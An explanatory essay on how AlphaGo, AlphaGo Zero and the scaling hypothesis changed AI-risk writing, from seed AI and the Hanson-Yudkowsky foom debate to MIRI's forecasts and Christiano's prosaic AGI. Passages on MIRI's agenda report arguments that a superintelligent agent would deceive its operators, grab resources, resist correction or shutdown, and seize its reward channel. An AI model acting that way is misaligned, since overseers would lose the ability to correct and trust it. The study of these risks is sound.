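# How AlphaGo, GPT-2, GPT-3 and the scaling hypothesis changed writing about AI risk

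## What did AI risk writers expect before AlphaGo?

AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence will cause a catastrophe for humanity, up to and including extinction. People wrote about it long before anyone had built the kind of system that now worries them. From about 2000 to 2015, many of the leading authors imagined a hand-written program that would then rewrite its own code. By the early 2020s, most writers expected a very large neural network trained on enormous amounts of data, and they expected it sooner than the earlier authors had expected theirs. The developments in between included AlphaGo, the program from the London laboratory DeepMind that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016; GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-3 (2020), text-generating networks from the company OpenAI; and the scaling hypothesis, the claim that simple networks become generally intelligent when trained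 at large enough scale on varied enough data.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do most intellectual tasks about as well as people can. A timeline is a forecast of when AGI will arrive, usually given as probabilities by year, such as a 10% chance by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2050.

A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output through long chains of simple arithmetic. What the network can do depends on the numbers used in this arithmetic, called weights. Programmers choose the network's layout, but a training procedure sets the weights. This procedure is almost always a form of gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that reduces the network's error.

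Gradient descent can be illustrated with a network that has a single weight, w, and an error of (w − 3)². If w starts at 1, the error is 4 and its slope is 2(w − 3) = −4, so the error falls as w rises. Gradient descent multiplies the slope by a small step size and subtracts the result from w. With a step size of 0.1, the new weight is 1 − 0.1 × (−4) = 1.4, and the error drops to 2.56. Another step takes w to 1.72 and the error to about 1.64. After enough steps w is very close to 3, although nobody set it to that value by hand. Large networks have billions of weights, and people can train one successfully without knowing how it works.

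Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding behaviour that scores well, as in winning games. Nobody has to supply the right move.

Researchers had all of these methods well before 2000. Most of the best-known writing on AI risk gave them a small part.

### The seed AI

The central argument goes back to a 1965 paper by the statistician I. J. Good. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, took that paper as its starting point. Good argued that if a machine surpassed every human at every intellectual activity, it could design a machine better than itself, because designing machines is an intellectual activity. The new machine could then design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

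Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in 2000 to build superintelligent AI safely. Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone, in *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, describe his "default scenario" of the time, in which the first self-modifying AI to exceed human ability rapidly becomes superintelligent and potentially gains nearly absolute physical power over the world. The process would start with a "seed AI", a program much less capable than its descendants but good enough at programming to begin improving itself.

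That process is called recursive self-improvement, and Yudkowsky had a specific mechanism in mind. If an AI uses algorithm X to store and retrieve memories, then writing a better algorithm than X is an ordinary programming task that also lets the AI improve itself. It can adopt the new algorithm and use its improved memory on its next task, which may be redesigning another part of itself. He argued that human science has no equivalent, because scientists improve their tools and methods while their brains stay much as they were ten thousand years ago. He expected an AI past some threshold to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it within weeks or hours, an event that he and his critics called "foom". Researchers were still studying the idea the year before AlphaGo's match. In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, Yampolskiy (2015) surveyed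 types of self-improving software and analysed the limits that the theory of computation sets on them.

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) treated benevolence as a design problem and set out the features and cognitive architecture that would produce it. Neural networks fitted this plan badly. In a chapter drafted for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2006) objected that networks trained by backpropagation (the standard way of computing the slopes for gradient descent) are opaque, and that a safe self-improving AI would have to preserve its goal precisely through every cycle of revision. He also compared the early hope that such networks would be intelligent to alchemy. He did not rule out opaque AI, but he thought it a terrible idea. The same chapter described a path to catastrophe in which researchers accumulate working algorithms without any deep understanding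 of the combined system, and believe without good grounds that the result will be friendly.

Writers usually modelled the finished machine as an agent that maximises expected utility. Such an agent assigns every outcome o a number U(o), weights it by the probability of that outcome given an action a, and takes the action with the highest total:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) · U(o)

An agent that maximizes the expected value of a utility function U would choose a 50% chance of an outcome worth 10 over a certain outcome worth 4, because the gamble is worth 5 on average. Human welfare affects its choices only to the extent that U includes it. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) argued that nearly any goal is easier to reach with more resources, so a superintelligent agent would by default have reason to take resources that people are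 using, deceive its operators, and resist attempts to correct it. The argument doesn't assume that the agent is malicious or built in a particular way.

### Why MIRI turned to mathematics

Soares and Fallenstein wrote that paper as MIRI's research agenda, and MIRI published it in December 2014 with *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014). In July 2016, MIRI retitled the paper to distinguish its agenda from a second one that MIRI was about to pursue in parallel. The new title introduced the label "agent foundations" for the mathematics of ideal reasoning agents.

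Given the picture above, it made sense for a safety institute to spend these years on logic and decision theory. Soares and Fallenstein argued that if a system becomes superintelligent by modifying itself, everything depends on whether the original program reasons correctly about its modifications. Testing cannot settle that. They cited a 2002 experiment in which Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary search to design an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular signal. The search instead produced a circuit that used tracks on the circuit board as a makeshift radio, picking up signals from nearby computers. A simulation containing only the parts that seemed relevant would not have found this solution, and a superintelligence could find far stranger ones.

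Smarter-than-human machines did not yet exist to be studied, and MIRI gave the lack of knowledge about how they would work as a reason for choosing formal research. Its agenda used the history of computer chess as a model. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere mechanism could play chess, since no move follows of necessity from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon explained how a machine could in principle play by searching through a tree of moves. The full tree is far too big to search, so his account did not yield a strong player, but it defined exactly what a chess program was approximating. MIRI hoped to develop a similar account of general intelligence, and expected the work to help whether smarter-than-human machines came "in ten years or in one hundred years".

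The open problems were concrete:

- **Trust in a successor.** An agent should be able to approve a smarter version of itself on the ground that both reason soundly. But Gödel's second incompleteness theorem prevents a consistent formal system of sufficient power from proving its own consistency, so an agent that relies on formal proof cannot simply certify a successor that reasons the same way.
- **Choice among copies.** Two identical programs each decide whether to cooperate or to betray the other. Standard causal reasoning holds the other's choice fixed and recommends betrayal, although the two are bound to choose alike and would both do better by cooperating.
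- **The off switch.** The designers want an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, and that has no incentive either to prevent the press or to bring it about.

A formal ideal called AIXI, devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, influenced all three. MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* notes that running it would take more computing power than all the matter in the universe can provide. Soares and Fallenstein objected instead that AIXI maximises a reward it receives through its own observations, so a very capable agent of this type would probably seize control of the observation channel rather than do the intended job.

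The seed-AI picture was one motive for the turn to technical work. Another, according to one participant in Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), was the belief that nobody else would do it. Still, the programme made most sense for designers who could choose how their agent reasons.

### Insights or content: the 2008 debate

In late 2008 Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, argued against foom in a debate with Yudkowsky that ran for several weeks on the blog they shared. MIRI later collected the posts in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Hanson accepted that AI might transform the economy very quickly, but he doubted that one project could go from obscurity to world domination before anyone else caught up.

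Hanson began with Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 the team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Despite this very strong head start on a self-improving technology, it had lost most of its funding and broken up by the early 1970s. Hanson argued that this happened because useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones come from a large community of builders and users.

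Yudkowsky thought the comparison missed what was new, since Engelbart's tools never improved the brains that designed them. He argued that the growth curve changes once improvement feeds back into the improver. If a bond pays $10 a year and its owner spends the money, the total paid out grows linearly, y = mt. If the owner reinvests the interest, growth is proportional to what has already accumulated, dy/dt = my, so y grows exponentially. Yudkowsky said such equations could not describe a real self-improving AI and showed only why past trends might be a bad guide.

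Self-improvement can also stop early. An optimising compiler (a program that makes other programs run faster) can process its own code, gain perhaps 50% in speed, and gain nothing more after that. EURISKO, a program that Douglas Lenat wrote to revise its own rules of thumb, improved a little and then stalled. Yudkowsky claimed that a self-improving system should either stall like this or improve explosively, because steady improvement at a pace humans could follow would require exactly the right rate of diminishing returns. As evidence that returns do not diminish near the human level, he pointed out that the human brain is only about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size, and that blind natural selection got from chimpanzee-like minds to ours without any visible slowdown.

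This is thin evidence for such a large conclusion, and Hanson challenged it. He replied that in real economies dozens of factors speed one another up, and the result is usually ordinary exponential growth. He then recast the disagreement as one about architecture, meaning a system's most basic design choices, and content, the many small modular pieces that fill it in. Twenty deep architectural insights that each doubled a system's power would multiply it about a millionfold, but he thought even that was nowhere near enough for one AI to take over the world. In his view, AI research kept reusing a few architectures that had far too little content. If content matters most and firms can trade it, the whole industry might advance quickly without any single AI getting far ahead.

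Hanson's favoured example was Cyc, Lenat's later project, whose staff typed common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand. Yudkowsky was dismissive of Cyc. He thought the program could do almost nothing if every English word in it were replaced with a random symbol. Hanson in turn dismissed the idea of creating human-level intelligence "by just feeding raw data into the right math-inspired architecture" as "pure fantasy".

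It would be unfair to judge the exchange by that remark, which reads badly now. Pressed by Yudkowsky, Hanson added that an AI would have to inherit "big chunks of the vast human content heritage", which is a fair description of what a network gets from training on internet text. Yudkowsky, supposedly the advocate of hand design, said he pictured a system that starts with less built-in information than a human baby and learns the rest as it runs. He wanted people to understand the learning procedure but did not expect them to write down the knowledge themselves. Each man partly described what came later, but neither described a plain network made very large. When DeepMind released AlphaGo Zero in 2017, Yudkowsky read it as support for his side, and Hanson disagreed.

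If one AI can surpass everyone else, its goals decide the future, so the urgent task is to get those goals right beforehand. In Hanson's world of many competing AIs, insurance, liability law and trade could still play a role. Yudkowsky objected that even evenly matched AIs might together leave humans behind and find it convenient to get rid of them. Hanson answered that the AIs would hesitate to wreck property rights and other institutions because they would need them to keep peace among themselves, and the two never settled the disagreement.

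### Other routes to AGI

AI risk writers also considered routes other than hand-written seed AI. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which brought these arguments to a wide public, discussed emulations of scanned human brains, biological enhancement of human intelligence, brain–computer interfaces, and better networks of people and machines. Hanson thought brain emulations were a likely way for the transition to begin. In the FAQ that discusses AIXI, MIRI wrote of "many paths" to AGI, including neural networks as a way to build dozens of separate components for someone to piece together.

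A few people already wanted to train an AI's goals instead of writing them. In the early 2000s, Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, proposed using reinforcement learning with human happiness as the reward. In a later version, the system would learn to recognise happiness from people's expressions of agreement, and that recognition would reinforce its actions. AI companies later used a similar method to train chatbots on human ratings. In a mailing-list exchange titled *Re: Two draft papers*, Yudkowsky wrote that the problem he had raised applied to supervised learning (training on labelled examples) and reinforcement in general, and that Hibbard could not answer it by appealing to some unspecified better algorithm. Hibbard replied that Yudkowsky had shown only that primitive systems fail, such as ones that cannot tell a human from a smiley face.

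A minority expected computing power to be decisive, among them the roboticist Hans Moravec, who extrapolated hardware trends to the point where machines would match the brain. Yudkowsky knew this view and put it at the top of a list of misguided plans during the 2008 debate. The plan was to estimate how many operations the brain performs each second, raise the money for a supercomputer that matches it, and run the most advanced neural network algorithms available. He called this hitting the problem of intelligence "with a really big rock". He allowed that two other plans on the list, copying the brain in detail and re-running evolution on a vast computer, would work eventually, but he did not say the same of the neural network plan.

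## What did risk writers conclude from AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero?

Seven years after Yudkowsky dismissed the neural network plan, DeepMind did something close to it for the board game Go. Its program, AlphaGo, combined neural networks with a search method that Go programmers already used. In October 2015 it became the first program to beat a professional player on the full-sized board without a handicap. Risk writers disagreed about what this meant for AGI, and their disagreement depended partly on how the program worked.

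### How AlphaGo worked

Go players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid and try to surround more territory than their opponent. A player has about 250 legal moves each turn and a game lasts about 150 moves, so there are roughly 250^150, or 10^360, possible sequences. For chess the figure is about 10^123. No computer can search all the sequences in either game. A program can save work by looking a limited number of moves ahead and estimating who is winning from there, or by ignoring moves that look bad. Before AlphaGo, chess programmers had written good rules for estimating who is winning, but nobody had managed this for Go. The best Go programs, which had reached the level of a strong amateur, instead used Monte Carlo tree search, which plays many quick simulated games from a position to the end and averages the results.

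*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) described how DeepMind trained networks to choose moves and judge positions. DeepMind first trained a "policy network" to predict a human expert's next move, using about 30 million positions from games on an online Go server. After about three weeks of training on 50 graphics processors, the network predicted the expert's move 57% of the time. DeepMind also trained a cruder predictor that was right 24% of the time but ran about 1,500 times faster.

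The policy network then improved through self-play, in which it played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. The training procedure made the winner's moves more likely and the loser's less likely after each game. After one day and about 1.3 million games, the new version beat the original more than 80% of the time.

Another network, the "value network", learned to estimate the winner from the position alone. When DeepMind trained it on complete human games, it memorised them, because successive positions in a game differ by a single stone and share the same result. DeepMind therefore generated 30 million positions, each from a different self-play game, and trained the network on those for a week.

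During a match, AlphaGo ran many simulations from the current position. At each point a simulation followed the move a with the highest value of

Q(a) + u(a), where u(a) is proportional to P(a) / (1 + N(a)).

Q is the average result of earlier simulations that went through the move, P is the probability that the policy network gives it, and N is the number of earlier visits. The bonus u sends the search first to moves that an expert might play, and it shrinks with every visit. If one move has P = 0.4 and nine visits, and another has P = 0.1 and one visit, their bonuses are proportional to 0.04 and 0.05, so the second move gets the larger bonus. When a simulation reached a new position, AlphaGo averaged the value network's estimate with the result of one quick game played out by the crude predictor. It used that score to update Q for every move on the path. After all the simulations, it played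 the move it had visited most.

AlphaGo still depended a good deal on human knowledge. The policy network trained only on human games guided the search better than the stronger self-play version did. Silver and colleagues suggested this was because people spread their choices over several promising moves. Programmers also gave the networks some hand-chosen information, such as whether a move would succeed in a "ladder", a standard capturing sequence.

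AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs. It beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0 in formal games, although he won two of the five faster informal games. DeepMind announced the result in late January 2016. In March a version with larger networks beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1.

### What AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero removed

In October 2017, DeepMind's *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) introduced AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned without any human games. AlphaGo Zero also dropped the hand-chosen features and quick simulated games that AlphaGo had used, and merged the policy and value networks into one.

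AlphaGo Zero's search acts as the network's teacher. For each position the network outputs move probabilities p and an estimate v of the result. A search of 1,600 simulations then produces better move probabilities, π, because it has looked ahead. The program plays a whole game against itself this way and records the result z, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Gradient descent then reduces the error

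l = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖².

The first term penalises a wrong guess about the winner. The second penalises move probabilities that differ from those of the search. If the search gives all its probability to one move and the network gave that move 20%, this term is about 1.6. It falls to about 0.1 once the network gives the move 90%. The last term keeps the weights θ small so that the network does not just memorise its games. The network learns to predict the results of the slower search, which makes the next round of searching stronger.

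AlphaGo Zero started from random moves and, after 36 hours of training, overtook the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol. After 72 hours and 4.9 million games, it beat that version 100–0. DeepMind then trained a larger network for 40 days. It won 89–11 against AlphaGo Master, an unpublished version that had beaten top professionals 60–0 in online games. Silver and colleagues rated all the versions on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games.

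| Version | Date of main match | Trained on human games? | Chips used in play | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, Fan Hui match | October 2015 | Yes | 176 GPUs | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo, Lee Sedol match | March 2016 | Yes | 48 TPUs (Google's own AI chips) | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | January 2017 | Yes | 4 TPUs | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40-day run | 2017 | No | 4 TPUs | 5,185 |

DeepMind also trained a network of the same design on human games. It predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day. In another experiment, DeepMind held the training data fixed and varied only the network's design. A newer type of layer added more than 600 Elo points, and merging the policy and value networks added about 600 more.

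*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, December 2017) extended the method beyond Go. AlphaGo Zero had made use of Go's symmetry, since rotating or reflecting a position doesn't change how good it is for either player, and DeepMind had tuned its search for Go. The new program, AlphaZero, used neither the symmetry nor the game-specific tuning, and it allowed for draws. In the first published match, it played 100 games of chess against Stockfish, a world-champion program, and won 28 and drew the rest.

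A year later, Silver, Hubert and colleagues published a fuller evaluation in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*. They reported that AlphaZero won 155 and lost 6 of 1,000 chess games against Stockfish. It also won 91.2% of its games against Elmo, the champion program at shogi (Japanese chess), and 61% of its Go games against the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days. Training took about 9 hours for chess, 12 hours for shogi and 13 days for Go. In chess, AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second, compared with 60 million for Stockfish.

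The training times were short partly because DeepMind used 5,000 TPUs to generate the self-play games. Nine hours on that many chips is about five years on one. DeepMind also trained a separate copy for each game, so the copy that played chess could not play Go. In its announcement, *AlphaZero*, DeepMind acknowledged that AI systems still often failed when a task changed slightly.

### Yudkowsky's reactions in 2016

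On 27 January 2016 Yudkowsky wrote on Facebook that AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui was a sign that little time might remain before AGI. He did not count Deep Blue's 1997 victory over the chess champion Garry Kasparov or self-driving cars as such signs. The methods that work for chess fail at Go, which people play largely by intuition. Yudkowsky took human skill at Go as evidence that the brain's cortex has a learning method that generalises well. A neural network had now done something similar, and an earlier DeepMind system had learned dozens of Atari video games with a single design.

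He was alarmed by the suggestion that human intelligence is "not that complicated" and that existing algorithms were already touching on its foundations, though he did not conclude that deep learning (the training of networks with many layers) would be the final algorithm. He also judged that computer Go had jumped at least a decade ahead of its trend, and counted this as evidence against the view that progress always follows a smooth curve. He named a similar jump in machine programming as a possible next sign.

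This was a considerable shift for someone who had once compared early hopes for neural networks to alchemy. The post contained no dates or probabilities, so it is impossible to say how far his timeline moved. That September he called it "terrifying" that researchers could use enough GPU power for their training methods to work at all.

Yudkowsky (2016) wrote *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins* after the second game of the Lee Sedol match and posted it during the third. He suspected that Lee had been losing almost throughout, although professional commentators had thought the games looked even, or good for Lee, before they drifted towards AlphaGo. AlphaGo maximised its probability of winning, whether by half a point or by fifty, so it did not need to build up a visible lead. People had assumed that a strong player would take territory early because strong human players do.

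He thought the same would hold for a superintelligent agent pursuing a goal in the real world. The best way to predict its actions would be to ask which would get it the most of what it wants, and those actions might make no sense to an observer until it had won. He compared the observer to someone in the eleventh century looking at the plans for an air conditioner, who could not see why it would cool a house because they would not know how pressure and heat are related.

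Then Lee won the fourth game, in which AlphaGo made moves that were simply bad. Yudkowsky added a note that the loss had at least partly invalidated his post. He wrote that the games might have looked even because of a quirk of Monte Carlo search, not because AlphaGo's style was too deep for people to follow. He used "Kasparov Window" for the stage at which a machine is partly superhuman but still has flaws a person can exploit, and allowed that this stage might last longer than he had thought.

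He now wrote that AlphaGo was probably "superhuman with bugs", and that MIRI had not thought much about AI of this kind. One reason he gave was that such AI matters only if AGI does little or no self-improvement, a case MIRI had just begun to consider. This may be the most useful remark in the piece. A seed AI would quickly fix its own bugs, but a trained network that cannot rewrite itself may stay highly capable and unreliable for as long as people use it, so its designers have to plan for both its ability and its errors.

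Yudkowsky also returned to the 2008 debate. AlphaGo had gone from beating Fan Hui to beating Lee in five months. DeepMind had not bought components from other makers of Go programs, and it had ignored most of the fine tuning in the best existing programs. He argued that one company with a big insight had jumped ahead of everyone else, as his side of the debate would predict.

Hanson answered on his blog that this is normal for a single product. A small, secretive team can sometimes make a large advance in one product, but a nation's progress is much steadier because it combines the work of many teams. He compared a Go program to a product, and an AGI that could do nearly every mental task in the economy to a nation, because of its range of abilities. He asked anyone who disagreed to collect data on many software projects and show that some class of AI programs gains more from single innovations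 than other software does.

Some readers took the match as evidence against "foom", a sudden explosion in AI capability. In *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*, a discussion thread on the forum LessWrong, one participant asked whether MIRI should rethink its approach now that neural networks were doing so well. The thread also included the view that AI research had proved "more incremental and predictable than we thought", and that the main danger was probably not a lone inventor building an AI in a garage that suddenly became powerful. Another comment said MIRI was betting that its own unusual route to AI would be easier than the mainstream one, and that this looked increasingly unlikely.

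The thread also quoted Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, who guessed that learning Go without human games would take "a few months or so". After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero surpassed the version of AlphaGo that Hassabis was presenting when he made that guess.

### MIRI's new forecast

MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) is the clearest record of a changed forecast from this period. Senior staff now thought shorter AGI timelines more likely than they had before. They listed four pieces of evidence: AlphaGo, the growing money and excitement in AI research, researchers' greater willingness to think about AGI, and signs that the groups pursuing it could make a profit.

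On average, MIRI's researchers had become moderately more confident than a year or two earlier that AGI would arrive before 2035. They did not agree on a timeline, and their combined estimate was still a medium-to-high probability that there would be no AGI by then. MIRI did not publish percentages.

MIRI interpreted AlphaGo differently from how Yudkowsky had during the match. A footnote said that AlphaGo was not a large conceptual advance. MIRI thought existing techniques had met "surprisingly few obstacles when scaled" to a game that is very hard for people and depends heavily on recognising patterns. It inferred that AI needed fewer major breakthroughs to rival people in other domains too. If this is right, AlphaGo is better evidence for short timelines than for a foom that starts with one team's secret insight, because any rich laboratory can buy more computers to scale up known methods.

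The shorter timelines changed MIRI's research plans. If AGI comes soon, researchers have less time to replace today's methods, so AGI is more likely to resemble current machine learning. MIRI planned to give this possibility more attention, hire software engineers who could test safety ideas on working systems, and build closer ties with DeepMind and OpenAI. It also decided to keep some exploratory work private, at least through late 2017, in case publishing it brought AGI nearer.

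MIRI continued its mathematical work, and the research it expected to publish that year was still largely about decision theory and reasoning under uncertainty. MIRI said it had already been moving toward its new priorities. AlphaGo sped up this change, which had begun for several reasons.

### A sign, but no fire alarm

In October 2017 Yudkowsky published an essay against waiting for a clearer warning. He began with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Latané and Darley, in which students filled out a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Students responded 75% of the time when they were alone, but only 10% of the time when they sat with two actors who ignored the smoke. Yudkowsky argued that people in a group look to one another before reacting because nobody wants to seem frightened over nothing. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, but it solves this problem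 by letting everyone know that it is acceptable to leave.

Yudkowsky predicted that AGI would have no such alarm, because people could explain away every sign short of AGI itself. He didn't expect experts to supply one either, since even the people building a technology can misjudge how close it is. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. At a conference where most of a panel agreed that AGI was very far off, Yudkowsky asked for the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. He got two hesitant answers, one of which was a score of 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences that take common sense to tell what a pronoun refers to. A few months later researchers made a large and unexpected advance on that problem, though they remained below 80%.

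In "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence" (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky used AlphaGo as an example of a sign of AGI that people could dispute. He wrote that Deep Blue had mainly shown that chess was easier than people supposed, while AlphaGo looked like a set of fairly general techniques applied to Go. AlphaGo also made the human cortex's learning abilities seem less impressive to him, and easier to match with gradient descent and many GPUs. But he didn't use it to predict when AGI would arrive. He wrote that a computer victory at Go might reliably come ten years before AGI, but that to know this, one would need to watch a thousand Earths go through similar events.

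It is consistent to believe that evidence shortens a timeline and that nobody can say how long the timeline is, but this view is very hard to check afterwards. The essay gave readers no way to tell whether AlphaGo should move their forecast from 2050 to 2040 or only to 2049.

### Did AlphaGo Zero settle the foom debate?

That same month, Yudkowsky's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* argued that the new program favoured his side against Hanson. Hanson had stressed content built up by many firms, but AlphaGo Zero used none of what people had learned about Go over many centuries and played better as a result. It came from a single laboratory and was simpler than earlier versions. In about two years, Go programs had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to playing far better than any human, without any program redesigning itself. Yudkowsky concluded that something like foom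 doesn't even need self-improvement.

DeepMind's own experiments give this argument some support, because they show that architecture, which Hanson had played down, clearly mattered for this task. The two changes to the network's design added about 1,200 Elo points when the networks were trained on the same data, roughly twice the gap between the versions of AlphaGo that played Fan Hui and Lee Sedol.

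But Go suits the method unusually well. The rules determine which position follows each move and who has won at the end, so a program can generate as many correctly scored practice games as its owners can pay for. Silver and colleagues listed the knowledge AlphaGo Zero was still given: the rules, the scoring system, the grid shape of the board and its symmetries. Nobody has a comparable rulebook for running a company or curing a disease. Yudkowsky accepted that Go is a closed system, but replied that people had the same rules and still needed centuries to learn what the program learned in three days. He challenged Hanson's supporters to write down their new assumption, that the real world contains facts even a very fast learner cannot pick up quickly, and then see whether it held.

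Hanson granted in his reply that an economy run by AI might grow faster than today's, but he doubted that one small system could outgrow the rest of the world across the full range of useful tasks. He noted that computer science has long produced simple, general tools that beat people at particular jobs, such as sorting a list or fitting a line to data, and he welcomed AlphaGo Zero as another. But he argued that most real problems need complicated combinations of such tools, and that the hard part is managing the complexity. One more simple tool was therefore very weak evidence about whether simple tools would ever be enough. He thought the complexity of the most broadly capable systems would be much better evidence, and the human brain, arguably the best existing example, looked complex to him. He estimated from past rates of progress, averaged over all domains, that human-level AI might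 take centuries.

Several readers thought he was undercounting the cases in which one method had replaced many specialised ones. Neural networks of the same general kind had already transformed image recognition and learned to play Atari games, so AlphaGo Zero was at least the third or fourth. One reader suggested that both sides could test their views by checking whether, over a long period, AI systems became more capable without becoming more complex.

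Given the evidence available in 2017, Hanson was right that a program for one board game cannot show how complicated a general intelligence must be. His reply was weaker on how such programs were changing. DeepMind's programs had become both simpler and stronger from the Lee Sedol version to AlphaGo Zero, which one would not expect if strength comes from accumulated detail. Readers could later test that theory on much broader systems, GPT-2 and GPT-3.

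### How surprising was AlphaGo?

Many of these arguments assume that AlphaGo arrived far ahead of expectations. Silver and colleagues wrote that people had thought a victory over a professional was at least a decade away. They cited surveys from 2000 and 2002 and a magazine article from 2014. The two surveys were published more than a decade before AlphaGo's victory, so that forecast would have been correct when they appeared.

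Bostrom's *Superintelligence* contains a better example of a failed forecast. He noted that Go programs had been improving by about one amateur dan (rank) a year, and that at this rate they might beat the world champion in about a decade. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol less than two years after the book appeared.

Anyone following the research had some warning more than a year before the Lee Sedol match. Maddison, Huang and colleagues (2014), in *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained a 12-layer network to predict expert moves, and it was right 55% of the time, about as often as a strong amateur. Without any search, it played as well as a leading program that simulated two million positions per move. Larger networks played much better. A three-layer network beat GnuGo, an older program, in 3% of games, while the 12-layer network beat it in 97%. Maddison and colleagues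 also found little sign that their network was memorising its data, which suggested that further improvement was possible. Another team had independently built a similar, smaller network at about the same time.

Users of the prediction site Metaculus seem to have been surprised when DeepMind announced the Fan Hui result in January 2016. But their question covered only 2016, so someone who expected a computer victory in 2018 could reasonably have given a low probability. On the eve of the Lee Sedol match, forecasters on Metaculus gave AlphaGo a 64% chance of winning, and those on a similar site, Good Judgment Open, gave it 65%. Both forecasts had been fairly steady since early February.

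Years later, Yudkowsky instead recalled that superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, had given AlphaGo about a 20% chance, and that he had bet along with them. When a reader pointed to the two sites, he replied that those were open to everyone, while he was remembering superforecasters. He had also written in 2017 that he would not have predicted AlphaGo and had lost money betting against the speed of its progress. His alarm therefore partly reflects his own earlier expectations, since the wider crowd of forecasters correctly favored AlphaGo once they knew about Fan Hui.

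In September 2021, Yudkowsky argued about whether AlphaGo broke the long-run trend with Paul Christiano, a researcher who works on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Christiano thought the version that played Fan Hui was close to the trend. It came roughly four years after the best programs of 2012 and was four or five amateur ranks stronger, with about one of those ranks coming from using more computing power during play.

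AlphaGo Zero looked far ahead of the earlier trend in computer Go. Christiano estimated that programs had been improving by about 200 Elo points a year, and that the strongest AlphaGo Zero was about 3,200 points above the 2012 programs. At the earlier rate, that gain would have taken 16 years instead of five, which put AlphaGo Zero 11 years ahead of schedule. Some of the gap came from better hardware, and ratings based on self-play tend to exaggerate differences at the top. Christiano initially granted a lead of about five years over the nearest competition, and his final best guess was that AlphaGo Zero was about ten years ahead of the trend.

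The size of the jump depends on the baseline. In DeepMind's tournament, the single-machine AlphaGo of 2015 rated 961 points above Crazy Stone, the strongest rival program, although it ran on more powerful hardware. At 200 points a year, that lead is nearly five years of progress. A program can be on trend relative to 2012 and still be far ahead of its competitors if they have slowed down since. Yudkowsky distrusted Christiano's use of ranks and suspected that people had searched afterwards for a measure that made the jump look predictable. Christiano replied that his graph dated from 2014. By Christiano's figures, Yudkowsky's claim of a ten-year break was too strong for the program that beat Fan Hui and about right for AlphaGo Zero.

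Christiano and Yudkowsky still disagreed sharply about what the jump in Go ability implied for AGI. Christiano attributed the jump to how few people had been trying to build better Go programs, which let a well-funded team improve on them quickly. When a technology becomes valuable, he argued, many more people work on it, most of the easy gains disappear, and progress becomes steadier. He expected AI to develop as semiconductors, cars and aeroplanes had. Yudkowsky expected AGI to be more like the first aeroplane or the atomic bomb, which do very little until the last piece is in place. He said that having 95% of the technology for an artificial bacterium does not give you 95% of the effect of a living one.

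Christiano objected that the Wright brothers' aeroplane needed years of improvement before it was of much use, and that aviation became an industry during those years. He was also frustrated that Yudkowsky kept citing AlphaGo against him without naming a future event that they predicted differently and could bet on. But he agreed that if AI systems became good at AI research as suddenly as AlphaZero became good at board games, the transition would be extremely fast.

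## Why expect AGI without new ideas about intelligence?

AlphaGo had made Yudkowsky suspect that human intelligence was less complicated than people assumed. If so, people might be able to build AGI without discovering anything deep about intelligence. In November 2016, eight months after the Lee Sedol match, Christiano asked in *Prosaic AI alignment* what safety researchers should do in that case. He called AGI built this way "prosaic AGI".

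### Christiano's argument

Prosaic AGI can replicate human behaviour but involves no qualitatively new ideas about how intelligence works. Its builders would still learn things such as which of the known approaches succeeds and how to train very powerful models. Christiano thought this knowledge would help little with alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals people intend. Studying the finished system might make alignment researchers several times more efficient, but he did not expect it to show them how to proceed if they had no idea beforehand.

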